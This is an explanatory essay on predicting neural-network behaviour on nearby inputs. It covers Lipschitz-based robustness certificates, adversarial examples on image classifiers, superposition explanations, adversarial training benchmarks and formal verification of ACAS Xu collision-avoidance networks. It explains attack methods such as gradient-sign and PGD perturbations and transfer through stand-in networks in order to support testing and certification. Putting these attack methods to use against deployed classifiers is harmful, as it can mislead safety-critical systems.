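# Predicting how neural networks behave on nearly identical inputs, and what interpretability adds to safety certification

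## What it means to predict a network's answer on a nearby input

A neural network classifier takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed set. Engineers usually judge it by its accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled examples kept out of training. Test accuracy doesn't measure how the network behaves on inputs nearly identical to those examples. In *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) examined a network with over 90% accuracy that had won the Nexar challenge, a public contest to recognise traffic lights in dashboard-camera images. They changed one pixel in a photograph of a red light, and the network classified the result as green with 90% confidence. A person sees the same red light in both photographs. Across 1,000 images, their search changed the label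 by altering, on average, fewer than five of the 37,632 numbers in an image, and it took about a third of a second per image.

Knowing a network's answer on one image is not enough to predict its answer on another that looks the same. Anyone who relies on the network wants to know its answer on every input near a given one, but there are far too many such inputs to test them all.

### From numbers to scores

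The network passes the numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights set during training and adds up the results. It then usually applies a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer gives one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the answer.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, give an example small enough to do by hand, with two inputs (x1 and x2) and two scores (y1 and y2):

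z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2),  z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

z3 = ReLU(z1 + 3·z2),  z4 = ReLU(−z1 + 2·z2)

y1 = z3,  y2 = −2·z3 − z4

On the input (1, 0), z1 and z2 both equal 1, z3 equals 4 and z4 equals 1. The scores are 4 and −9, so the answer is label 1. On the nearby input (0.9, 0.1), the scores are 3.4 and −7.4, and the answer is again label 1. We can tell from the equations, without testing more points, that label 1 never has the lower score on any input. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so y1 is never below zero and y2 is never above it. At worst, the scores tie at zero.

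That prediction covers infinitely many inputs, and it comes from looking at how the network works. Nobody can do this by eye for a network with millions of weights, and much of the research on the problem aims to find substitutes.

### Which inputs count as nearby

Proving anything about "all nearby inputs" requires first defining which inputs count as nearby. This set is the neighbourhood of the original input, and a perturbation is any change that turns the original into another member of the set. For images, the usual neighbourhood is a ball, which contains every input within some distance ε (epsilon) of the original. The distance comes from a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Wicker and colleagues used L0,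 which counts how many numbers changed.

The choice of norm affects which inputs count as nearby. In a traffic-light image with 37,632 values scaled from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white changes three colour values from 0 to 1. This change has an L-infinity size of 1, the largest possible, and an L2 size of about 1.7. Shifting every value in the original image by 0.01 changes the brightness very slightly. That change has a similar L2 size, about 1.9, but an L-infinity size of only 0.01. A guarantee for the L-infinity ball of radius 0.01 therefore covers the brightness change but not the single-pixel change.

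*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a reason for preferring L-infinity. Digital images often store each colour value in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier should not react to differences that small. In the paper's best-known example, changing each value by at most 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can register, changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet assigned. The caption of a reprint in the radiology review *Convolutional neural networks* gives the labels as "panda" at 57.7% confidence before the change and "gibbon" at 99.3% after it. Even a ball this small contains too many images to check one by one. If each value in a traffic-light image can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, the number of possible images has about 18,000 digits.

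Balls also leave out changes that people would consider trivial. When a camera turns very slightly, the scene shifts by one pixel, and the pixel values at every sharp edge change a lot. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated this by moving the crop of a larger photograph one pixel at a time. Some one-pixel shift changed the label for about 7% of images with DINOv2, a large vision model trained on a huge image collection. With the older ResNet50, the figure was about 14%. An L-infinity guarantee at 0.007 would not cover any of these cases.

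The neighbourhood of a text consists of versions with typing errors, synonyms in place of words, or changes of format such as an extra line break. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) measures closeness by Levenshtein distance, the number of single characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. This works well for typing errors but is a poor measure of meaning. "The valve is not open" and "The valve is now open" are at distance 1, yet a network that gave the same answer to both would be wrong. Whoever defines a neighbourhood decides which differences should not matter, and any mistake in that decision carries over to the proof.

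### The margin divided by the Lipschitz constant

A network is locally robust at an input x for a radius ε if it gives the same answer on every input within distance ε of x. The simplest proof of this requires two quantities.

One is the margin, the gap between the score of the chosen label and that of the runner-up. For the small network above, the margin at (1, 0) is 4 − (−9) = 13. The answer cannot change until the margin has shrunk to zero. The other quantity is a limit on how fast the margin can shrink as the input moves. Write m(x) for the margin at x, and keep the same label as the reference when moving to another input x'. The margin has Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of inputs,

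|m(x) − m(x')| ≤ L × (distance from x to x').

It follows that

m(x') ≥ m(x) − L × (distance from x to x').

The right-hand side stays above zero as long as the distance is less than m(x)/L, so the answer cannot change within that radius. Given L, a guarantee for a new input requires only one run of the network and one division.

Suppose the margin is 2 and L is 4, so the radius is 2/4 = 0.5. If the engineers can prove only that L is no more than 400, the radius they can guarantee drops to 2/400 = 0.005, even though the network is the same. If these are L2 distances on an 8-bit image with values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 allows more than 16,000 colour values to change by one brightness step each. A radius of 0.005 allows only one colour value to change by one step, so the second guarantee is useless even though it is correct.

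The formula has several forms that are easy to confuse. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with a known Lipschitz constant, defines L for the whole list of scores instead of the margin. Under the L2 norm, the radius is then the margin divided by (√2 × L), because one score can fall while another rises. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a version for a family of norms. For text, Abad Rocamora and colleagues measure distance in edits and round the radius down, because the number of edits must be whole.

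### Why a good bound is hard to get

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, so no known exact method stays practical as networks grow. Engineers therefore work with upper bounds. The bound that takes the least computation is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. For the small network above, this product is 16.2 under the L2 norm, which is a good bound on the true value of 15.8.

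Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a bound that is far too loose for deep networks. Each constant measures how much a layer stretches its input in the direction it stretches most. Multiplying them assumes that this direction, as it comes out of one layer, lines up exactly with the direction the next layer stretches most, which rarely happens. Scaman and Virmaux worked out an idealised case with random directions, in which allowing for the mismatch shrinks the bound by a factor of about π per ReLU layer. A network with five layers of weights has four ReLU layers between them, so its bound shrinks by a factor of about 100.

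*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) gives a more extreme case. For a randomly generated network with 30 layers, the product of the layer constants was about 30 billion, while the network's actual sensitivity at the input being studied was 0.0015. A local bound, which has to hold only inside a small ball around one input, came much closer to that value. (The radius derived from a local bound must not exceed that of the ball in which the bound holds.) Random networks probably overstate the method's benefit, though. On a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, the local bounds made the average guaranteed radius about six times larger than the trivial global bound did, which is a useful gain but far smaller than a factor of billions. The other way to avoid a loose bound is to build the network so that its constant is small and known from the start, as Brau and colleagues describe.

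### Finding a counterexample, failing to find one, and proving there is none

An adversarial example is a nearby input, found by deliberate search, on which the network's answer changes though the correct answer does not. Finding one proves, without any theory, that the network is not locally robust around the original input.

Failing to find a nearby input that changes the network's answer is weak evidence that none exists, because the result depends on how thorough the search was. In Shifman and Weiss's experiment, a random one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label about 2.4% of the time. Picking the most damaging shift for each image raised this to about 6.5%. Brau and colleagues describe a history of defences that withstood known attacks and then failed against stronger or merely better-tuned ones.

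Measuring sensitivity instead of bounding it has the same problem. In *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, Kent (2022) attacks a network many times, averages how much the output moves per unit of change in the input, and divides the distance to the nearest tie between labels by that average. This is almost the same as dividing the margin by L, but it uses an average instead of a maximum, and Kent warns that the result substantially overestimates the provable radius. It may still be a useful estimate of how far the input can move before the network's answer is likely to change.

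A certificate is a proof, or a statistical guarantee with a stated error probability, that a property holds for every input in a stated set. A verifier is a program that issues such proofs. It is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it settles every case given enough time. The margin check is sound but not complete. For the small network at (1, 0), it guarantees a radius of about 0.8, but at radius 1 it returns "unknown", even though no other label scores higher than label 1 on any input. Complete verifiers exist for ReLU networks, but the problem they solve is NP-complete, so their running time can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

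A certifier's soundness also depends on whether its proof covers the arithmetic the computer performs. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) studied a margin-based certifier that had been formally proved correct for exact arithmetic, but computers round. For three image networks as trained, a search near the certified test images found no counterexample at the standard radii. Murray then modified the digit-recognition network by adding a million to each value in its last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the next layer. This change makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but on a computer it leaves rounding errors large enough to matter. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, the search found an image inside the certified radius that the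 network classified differently.

Rounding is unlikely to cause this much damage in a network that nobody has tampered with. But the untampered networks gave a clean result only because their rounding errors happened to be small. The certifier never checked the size of those errors, so its proof did not guarantee the result.

### Robust accuracy, certified accuracy and plain mistakes

Researchers usually report results over a whole test set. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still answers correctly under the attacks that somebody tried. Certified accuracy is the share that it answers correctly with a certificate for the whole neighbourhood. Suppose that out of 1,000 test images a network gets 950 right, 900 of them survive every attack, and 600 have certificates. The true share of images that are both correct and robust lies somewhere between 60% and 90%. Better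 attacks bring the upper figure down and better proofs bring the lower one up. (Brau and colleagues use "robust accuracy" for the true share itself, so it pays to check which meaning a paper has in mind.)

On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, Abad Rocamora and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 38.80% for one character edit and 13.93% for two. The other 61% of articles in the one-edit case include some that the network misclassified before any edit and some for which the method could not produce a proof, so 61% is not the share that one edit can flip.

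A certified answer can still be wrong. If the network classifies a red light as green with a large margin, the margin check will issue a certificate, and the certificate will be valid because every image in the ball gets the answer "green". Some definitions of local robustness, including Kwiatkowska and Zhang's, also require the answer to match the correct label. That works on a test set, which is already labelled, but there are no labels on the road, so a certificate computed while driving can only establish that the answer is stable.

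### What a person who approves the system needs

The margin check uses the network's scores and a bound on its sensitivity, but not what the network is computing. The argument that label 1 never loses came instead from seeing what the network's parts do. Mechanistic interpretability tries to do the same for networks that nobody can read by eye. Researchers reverse engineer the network's computation into parts that a person can understand, for instance by finding which properties of the input it represents and how later layers use them. Such an account can suggest why an answer should stay the same on nearby inputs, but confirming that it does still takes a test or a proof.

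A certifying authority, such as an aviation regulator, has a different decision to make. It does not certify an answer on one photograph. It approves a system for use, or refuses to, on evidence that the system meets stated safety requirements within a stated range of conditions, the operational design domain. (The word "certification" covers both activities, which causes a good deal of confusion.)

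Developers often present that evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. For a car that used the network, they would need more than an accuracy above 90% on the Nexar images. They would have to identify the dangerous error, red classified as green, and argue that it is rare enough on the roads and in the weather where the car will drive. They would also have to show what stops the car when the error happens; Wicker and colleagues point out that a real controller would draw on other sensors. A proof of local robustness could support one step of that argument if developers also gave reasons to think that the proof covers the perturbations the camera will encounter.

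## Image classifiers: why an invisible change can flip the answer

Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that they could make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice. They found each change by searching for one that would raise the network's error. The same altered photograph could also fool a second network, even one trained on different images. Researchers call this transfer, and it makes attacks practical against a network that the attacker cannot inspect. As Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin explain in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, the attacker can build a stand-in network, alter an image to fool it, and use that image on the real network.

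Transfer between networks also ruled out the simple explanation that each network has its own random flaws left over from training, because a change tuned to one network would then have no particular reason to work on another.

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues, who got a network to label a panda a gibbon, argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions when the input changes slightly. Earlier explanations had blamed extreme nonlinearity, which was thought to leave pockets of wrong answers hidden among the right ones. An attacker can also choose which wrong answer the network gives. Bastounis and colleagues made three different invisible changes to a photograph of a peacock and got a network to label it a scorpion, a Rottweiler and a toaster.

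### Many small effects add up

The argument is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and picks one label if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative weight. Every input then pushes the score the same way, and the total push is

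n × ε × (average size of a weight).

If a classifier has 10,000 inputs and an average weight size of 0.1, changing each input by 0.01 can move the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10, although each input contributes only about 0.001.

Suppose instead that a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.01. If all the weights are the same size, each input moves the score by 0.001 in a random direction, and most of these changes cancel. The sum of n random signs is typically about √n in size, which here is 100, so the score moves by about 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Each input changes by as much as before, but the effect on the score is 100 times smaller. That ratio is √n, so the gap between random and worst-case changes widens as images get larger.

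A deep network is nonlinear, but a smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough distance. Over that distance, the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each input, serves as the weights. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, computes the whole gradient with little computation. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues changes every input by ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger attack that takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves the image back into the allowed ball whenever a step takes it outside.

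For a linear classifier, this account predicts which change will succeed and how large it must be. For a deep network, it gives a method that works very well but requires computing the gradient of that network or of a stand-in. It doesn't explain why the gradient points towards patterns that people ignore. Having many inputs also isn't enough to make a classifier fragile, because the sum doesn't grow with n if training shrinks the weights to compensate.

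### Why tests with random noise miss the problem

Suppose the linear classifier gives an image a score of 5, and an attack must move the score by just over 5 to change the label. Changing each input by just over 0.005 is enough if every change pushes the score toward the other label. A tester who doesn't know the weights tries changes ten times that size, 0.05 per input, with random signs. These typically move the score by only 0.5, a tenth of what is needed. The chance of changing the label is less than one in 10^21 per trial, so the tester will almost certainly never see a failure.

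Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, found the same thing in trained networks. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of classes. When a gradient-based attack changed an image's label, they measured the L2 size of the change, then tried 2,000 random changes at one, two, five and ten times that size. In the aeroplane-versus-cat network, which they present as typical, a small attack changed the label of most images. Random noise ten times larger mostly left the label unchanged, even where a person could barely make out the aeroplane.

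Their explanation comes from the geometry of high-dimensional space. Suppose two classes of images are balls of radius 1 whose centres are 0.1 apart, with the classifier's boundary halfway between them. The classifier would be nearly useless in three dimensions, where the balls overlap heavily, but it is almost perfect in very many dimensions. A random point's distance from its centre is spread over all n directions, so only about 1/√n of it lies along the line joining the two centres. When n is very large, nearly every point is therefore on the correct side of the boundary, about 0.05 away from it.

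Suppose n = 196,608, the number of values in a 256-by-256 colour image, and the points are spread evenly through the balls. The theorems of Sutton and colleagues then imply that a well-chosen change of L2 size 0.06 can flip the classifier's answer on all but about 3 points in 100,000. A random change of L2 size up to 0.6 flips the answer on a random point with a probability below one in 10^41.

Photographs do not fill balls evenly, and the theorems give weaker bounds for less even distributions. Bastounis and colleagues introduce this kind of theory with points on a high-dimensional sphere, where the right label depends on the hemisphere. Almost all the points lie near the equator, so a small change can carry a typical point across it and flip the answer of even a perfect classifier. But the right answer flips too, so this is not an adversarial example, whereas an invisible change to a photograph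 of a peacock leaves the right answer the same. The geometry is much better at explaining why random noise misses attacks than why a network's boundary runs so close to photographs that nobody would confuse.

A noise test is the right test for random sensor noise, but a certifying authority can learn almost nothing from it about the worst case, and little about structured changes such as the one-pixel shifts that Shifman and Weiss tried. Adding noise during training doesn't work well as a remedy either. When Sutton and colleagues trained networks with large random noise, accuracy dropped a lot and the networks remained about as easy to attack.

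### Patterns that predict the label but that people do not see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that networks are sensitive to invisible patterns because those patterns help classify images. In the paper, a "feature" is any number computed from the image, whether or not it means anything to a person. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, so f tends to be high for class +1 and low for class −1. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker changes every image, within the allowed ball, to make y × f(x) as small as possible. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but fails under attack. Training for accuracy alone rewards a network for using both robust and non-robust features.

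To test this, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. They then picked a wrong label for each training image, changed the image slightly so that the network gave that label, and stored the altered image with the wrong label. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with a picture of a dog labelled "cat", for example. They trained a new network from scratch on only these altered images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

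When the wrong labels were random, the new network classified about 63% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and about 95% for ordinary training. In a harsher version, each class always received the same wrong label, so every dog might be marked "frog". A network that learned what dogs look like would then call real dogs frogs, yet accuracy on ordinary photographs was still about 44%. Only the invisible change in the training images agreed with the labels, so it must have carried information that also holds for real photographs.

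The team also ran the reverse test, using a network trained to resist attacks to build a set of images that kept mainly the robust features. Ordinary training on that set produced a network with some resistance to attacks. Both experiments used real photographs, and both are causal because the researchers changed the training data and observed the effect.

This account explains transfer, because networks trained on similar data will learn similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues also checked one of its predictions and found that attacks on the original network transferred more often to the network designs that had learned more from the mislabelled images. But the account doesn't identify in advance which change will flip a network's answer for a particular photograph. In the main experiment, the researchers found the non-robust features by attacking a network.

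### More features than dimensions

Neither account describes what happens inside the network, which is where Gorton and Lewis (2025) looked for the cause in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. From here on, "feature" again means a property that a network represents internally, as a direction in its activations. A layer with 20 units can have at most 20 directions at right angles to each other. If it represents more than 20 features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap does little harm on ordinary images as long as only a few features are present at once.

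Write aᵢ for the strength of feature i and vᵢ for its direction, taken to have length 1. Reading off feature j from the layer gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every other feature i.

The first term is the feature itself and the sum is interference. The product vᵢ · vⱼ is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 or −1 for directions along the same line. Suppose 200 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.05, some positively and some negatively. If an ordinary image contains five of them at strength 1, the interference is at most 0.25, and the network can learn a threshold that filters it out. An attacker who activates all 200 at strength 0.1, matching each sign to the sign of the overlap, adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1. The network then responds as if feature j were fully present when it is absent. The adding-up argument thus applies to features as well as pixels, and the effect can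 repeat at every layer.

Gorton and Lewis, of the interpretability company Goodfire, tested the idea in a toy model introduced by Elhage and colleagues in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The model compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct them. The rarer the features are in the data, the more of them the model represents. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models, varying how rare the features were, and attacked each one with changes a tenth the size of a typical input. Models with more features per dimension were easier to attack, except that vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

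Gorton and Lewis then reversed the experiment with adversarial training, which means attacking the training examples and teaching the model to give the right output anyway. Models trained this way packed in fewer features. In one pair they compared closely, the ordinary model had about twice as much interference between features as the adversarially trained one. The toy models therefore give causal evidence in both directions, although changing the features' rarity also changes the inputs under attack. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have worked against the trend they found.

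The evidence from a real network is weaker. Gorton and Lewis took versions of ResNet18, a standard image network, that other researchers had adversarially trained against attacks of different sizes. Nobody can count the features in such a network, so they estimated superposition indirectly, by testing how well a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into candidate features, could reconstruct the activations. The autoencoder did better on the more robust versions, as expected if those versions had less superposition. But adversarial training might make activations simpler, and so easier to reconstruct, for other reasons. Gorton and Lewis also could not reduce superposition in ResNet18 directly and see whether the network became harder to attack, the experiment that would matter most to someone trying to build a robust classifier.

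### Predicting the attack from the geometry

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tried to predict attacks from the arrangement of a network's features. They built an artificial task in which each input is a list of pieces of evidence for different classes, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. One can therefore recompute the answer after an attack to check that it has not changed. The network compresses the evidence into m dimensions and then computes a score for each of k classes. Because m is smaller than k, the classes have to overlap.

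For this network, the most damaging small change has a formula. To turn class j into class k, the attacker changes each input in proportion to

v · (wₖ − wⱼ),

where v is the direction in which that input moves the compressed layer, and wₖ and wⱼ are the directions from which the network reads the two scores. Without overlap, only evidence for classes j and k would matter. With overlap, the best attack also changes evidence for unrelated classes, which is why it looks like noise.

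Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula with attacks that PGD found by search. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. The network's linearity helps explain this agreement, because it makes the formula the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows a closely related gradient.

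Their interventions are better evidence. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks produced an adversarial example at any size tested. Every change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. When they held the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, robust accuracy fell steadily. When they forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not affect that class's inputs.

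The researchers also tested whether attacks transfer between networks. If one network's features are a rotated copy of another's, every product v · (wₖ − wⱼ) is the same in both, and so is the best attack. They controlled how similar the arrangements were by changing which inputs tended to occur together in the training data. With no such correlations, networks trained from different random starting points ended up with different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single pattern of correlation covered all the classes, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. The geometry can therefore predict whether an attack on one network will work on another. So far, these transfer rates come only from the artificial task.

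The team also trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on real photographs, with a narrow layer before the final scores. They used only the final layer's weights to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the scores of all the other classes. For example, an attack that changed the network's answer from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Some of the agreement in the two-dimensional case follows from the design, because an attack has few directions in which to move, and that network was only 59% accurate before any attack.

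Some networks without a narrow layer behave similarly. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, can make a network use only a few of its dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues increased the penalty until 6 dimensions, rather than 29, captured nearly all the variation, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

These predictions cover side effects on other classes, but not which pixels to change or whether an attack within a given ball will succeed. The authors conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but they don't claim that it is necessary. A linear classifier, for example, can't have superposition because it has no hidden layer to pack features into, but small changes can still add up to a wrong answer if it relies on faint patterns that people ignore.

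### Why robust training reduces superposition

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects the fragile patterns of Ilyas and colleagues with the packing that Gorton and Lewis studied. Elimadi used the same toy model of 100 features in 20 dimensions, but made 30 features strong and 70 weak, with the weak ones representing non-robust features. At all four levels of rarity tested, adversarial training made the model drop exactly those 70 features. Ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels. On this account, adversarial training reduces interference because it discards fragile features, leaving the model fewer to pack in.

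The match is perfect partly because of how Elimadi set up the test. A strong feature could reach a value of 6 and a weak one only 0.2. He set the size of the attack to a tenth of the size of an average input, which comes mostly from the strong features. When features are rarest, the attack has a size of roughly 1, enough to overwhelm all the weak features together. The experiment shows that adversarial training drops features too weak to survive the attack. It remains an open question whether the fragile patterns in photographs are weak in this sense, and whether image networks drop them for the same reason.

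### Adversarial training and what it costs

Making a network larger does not protect it. *Dithering Defense* (2026) tested three sizes of the vision model DINOv2, from 21 million to 300 million parameters, on finding matching photographs of Oxford landmarks. Attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 3/255 defeated all three, and the strongest attack brought the retrieval score close to zero. Reducing each image to a few brightness levels before the model processed it restored most of the performance, especially for the largest model. But those attacks were not designed to get around the defence, and an attacker who knew about it might do better.

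The most widely used remedy is adversarial training. At each step, the program runs an attack such as PGD on the current batch of training images, then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the right labels on the attacked images. In symbols, it looks for the weights that minimise the average over training images of

the maximum, over every change δ in the allowed ball, of the error on x + δ.

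Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so the attack only estimates it, and the result comes with no proof. With the usual ten attack steps, each training step also takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

Researchers compare results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models, collected in July 2026, with ordinary networks. The newest of the 186 dated from 2024. A vision transformer from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues) comes close to the leader on CIFAR-10 and loses less accuracy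 on unaltered images. RobustBench also covers ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Images and L-infinity radius | Network | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% | Wu and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |

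The best figure for ImageNet is 71.54% under AutoAttack, which Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* by training larger models on more computer-generated images. The leaderboard's best is 62.12%, but the two figures are comparable only if the radius is the same. A better attack could lower any of these robust accuracies, and none of them is a certified accuracy.

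Training on generated images may also inflate the scores. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues point out that large synthetic training sets can closely resemble the benchmark's test images, which would give a model trained on them an advantage it might not have on other images.

The best ordinary networks score 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, but they often use different designs or more training data than robust ones. When Bunzel matched each robust model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet, and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. Many of the CIFAR matches are only approximate. We would expect such a loss if adversarial training makes a network stop relying on patterns that are useful but fragile.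 Developers who use robust models will see more mistakes on ordinary images, which most systems will process far more often than attacks.

More computing power will not close the gap soon. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted a formula to the results. Their best network, trained on 300 million generated images, reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The formula predicts a plateau near 90%, and reaching that level with the same methods would take roughly a billion times as much computation as they used.

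Human accuracy also levels off near 90%. In a small study, the same team showed people images that had fooled their best network and estimated that about a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their original labels. One image began as a horse, but after the attack people disagreed that it was one. Even a change as small as 8/255 per value can alter what a 32-by-32-pixel photograph shows. The benchmark still accepts only the original label, so a network that classified these images as people do would lose points.

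## Aircraft collision avoidance: proofs over whole regions of input

For a small network with few inputs, a program can sometimes go beyond attacking the network and prove that no input in a whole region produces a wrong answer. A popular test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. About once a second, the system takes in the position and movement of an intruder (another aircraft nearby) and gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the aircraft's heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3.

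The advisories come from a table that engineers computed in advance. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) explains how such tables are made. Engineers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which each advisory leads to several possible next positions with known probabilities. They assign penalties to near collisions, alerts and reversals of direction. A program calculates the expected penalty for every advisory at every point on a grid of possible encounters, and the system picks the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

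Engineers reduced this table by a factor of about 180, but it still takes up more than 2 GB, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). Current flight computers have hundreds of megabytes of memory, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude (nine values). Together the networks need less than 3 MB. Each has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the two aircraft's speeds. Each network gives every advisory a score, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

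These networks suit verification much better than an image classifier does. They have five inputs instead of tens of thousands, and each is a physical quantity, so an engineer can write "an intruder between 250 and 400 feet away, ahead and to the left" as a few inequalities. Nobody can do that for "a photograph of a red light". The table also provides a written specification, because it gives the intended advisory at every grid point.

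### A region of inputs and a forbidden output

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented a verifier that could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could. A property, in their sense, consists of a region of inputs and a condition on the scores. One of their ten properties says that if an intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. Its region contains every state in which

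- the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, between about 11 and 23 degrees to the left
- the aircraft flies at 100 to 400 feet per second and the intruder at 0 to 400
- the intruder's heading is within 0.3 degrees of exactly opposite.

Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input in this region for which some other advisory scores lower than "strong right". If it finds one, the property is false, and if it shows that none exists, the property holds for all the infinitely many states in the region.

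The conditions on inputs and scores are linear, and so are the sums inside the network. The ReLUs are not linear, but each has two linear cases. It is active when it passes its input on and inactive when it outputs zero. Once a program has chosen a case for every ReLU, all the conditions are linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, can determine whether any input satisfies them all. But 300 ReLUs have 2^300 combinations of cases, a number with 91 digits.

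Reluplex avoids most of these choices by postponing them. It treats a ReLU's input and output as separate variables, temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU function, and corrects the violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only if its input and output still don't match after five corrections.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny network whose output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They ask whether the output can be between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 and, to keep the sum correct, also raises the first ReLU's result to 0.5. That ReLU's input is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5. This forces x to be 0.5 and the second ReLU's input to be −0.5, and that ReLU's result is correctly still 0. All the conditions now hold, so Reluplex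 has shown that the answer is yes without having to choose a case.

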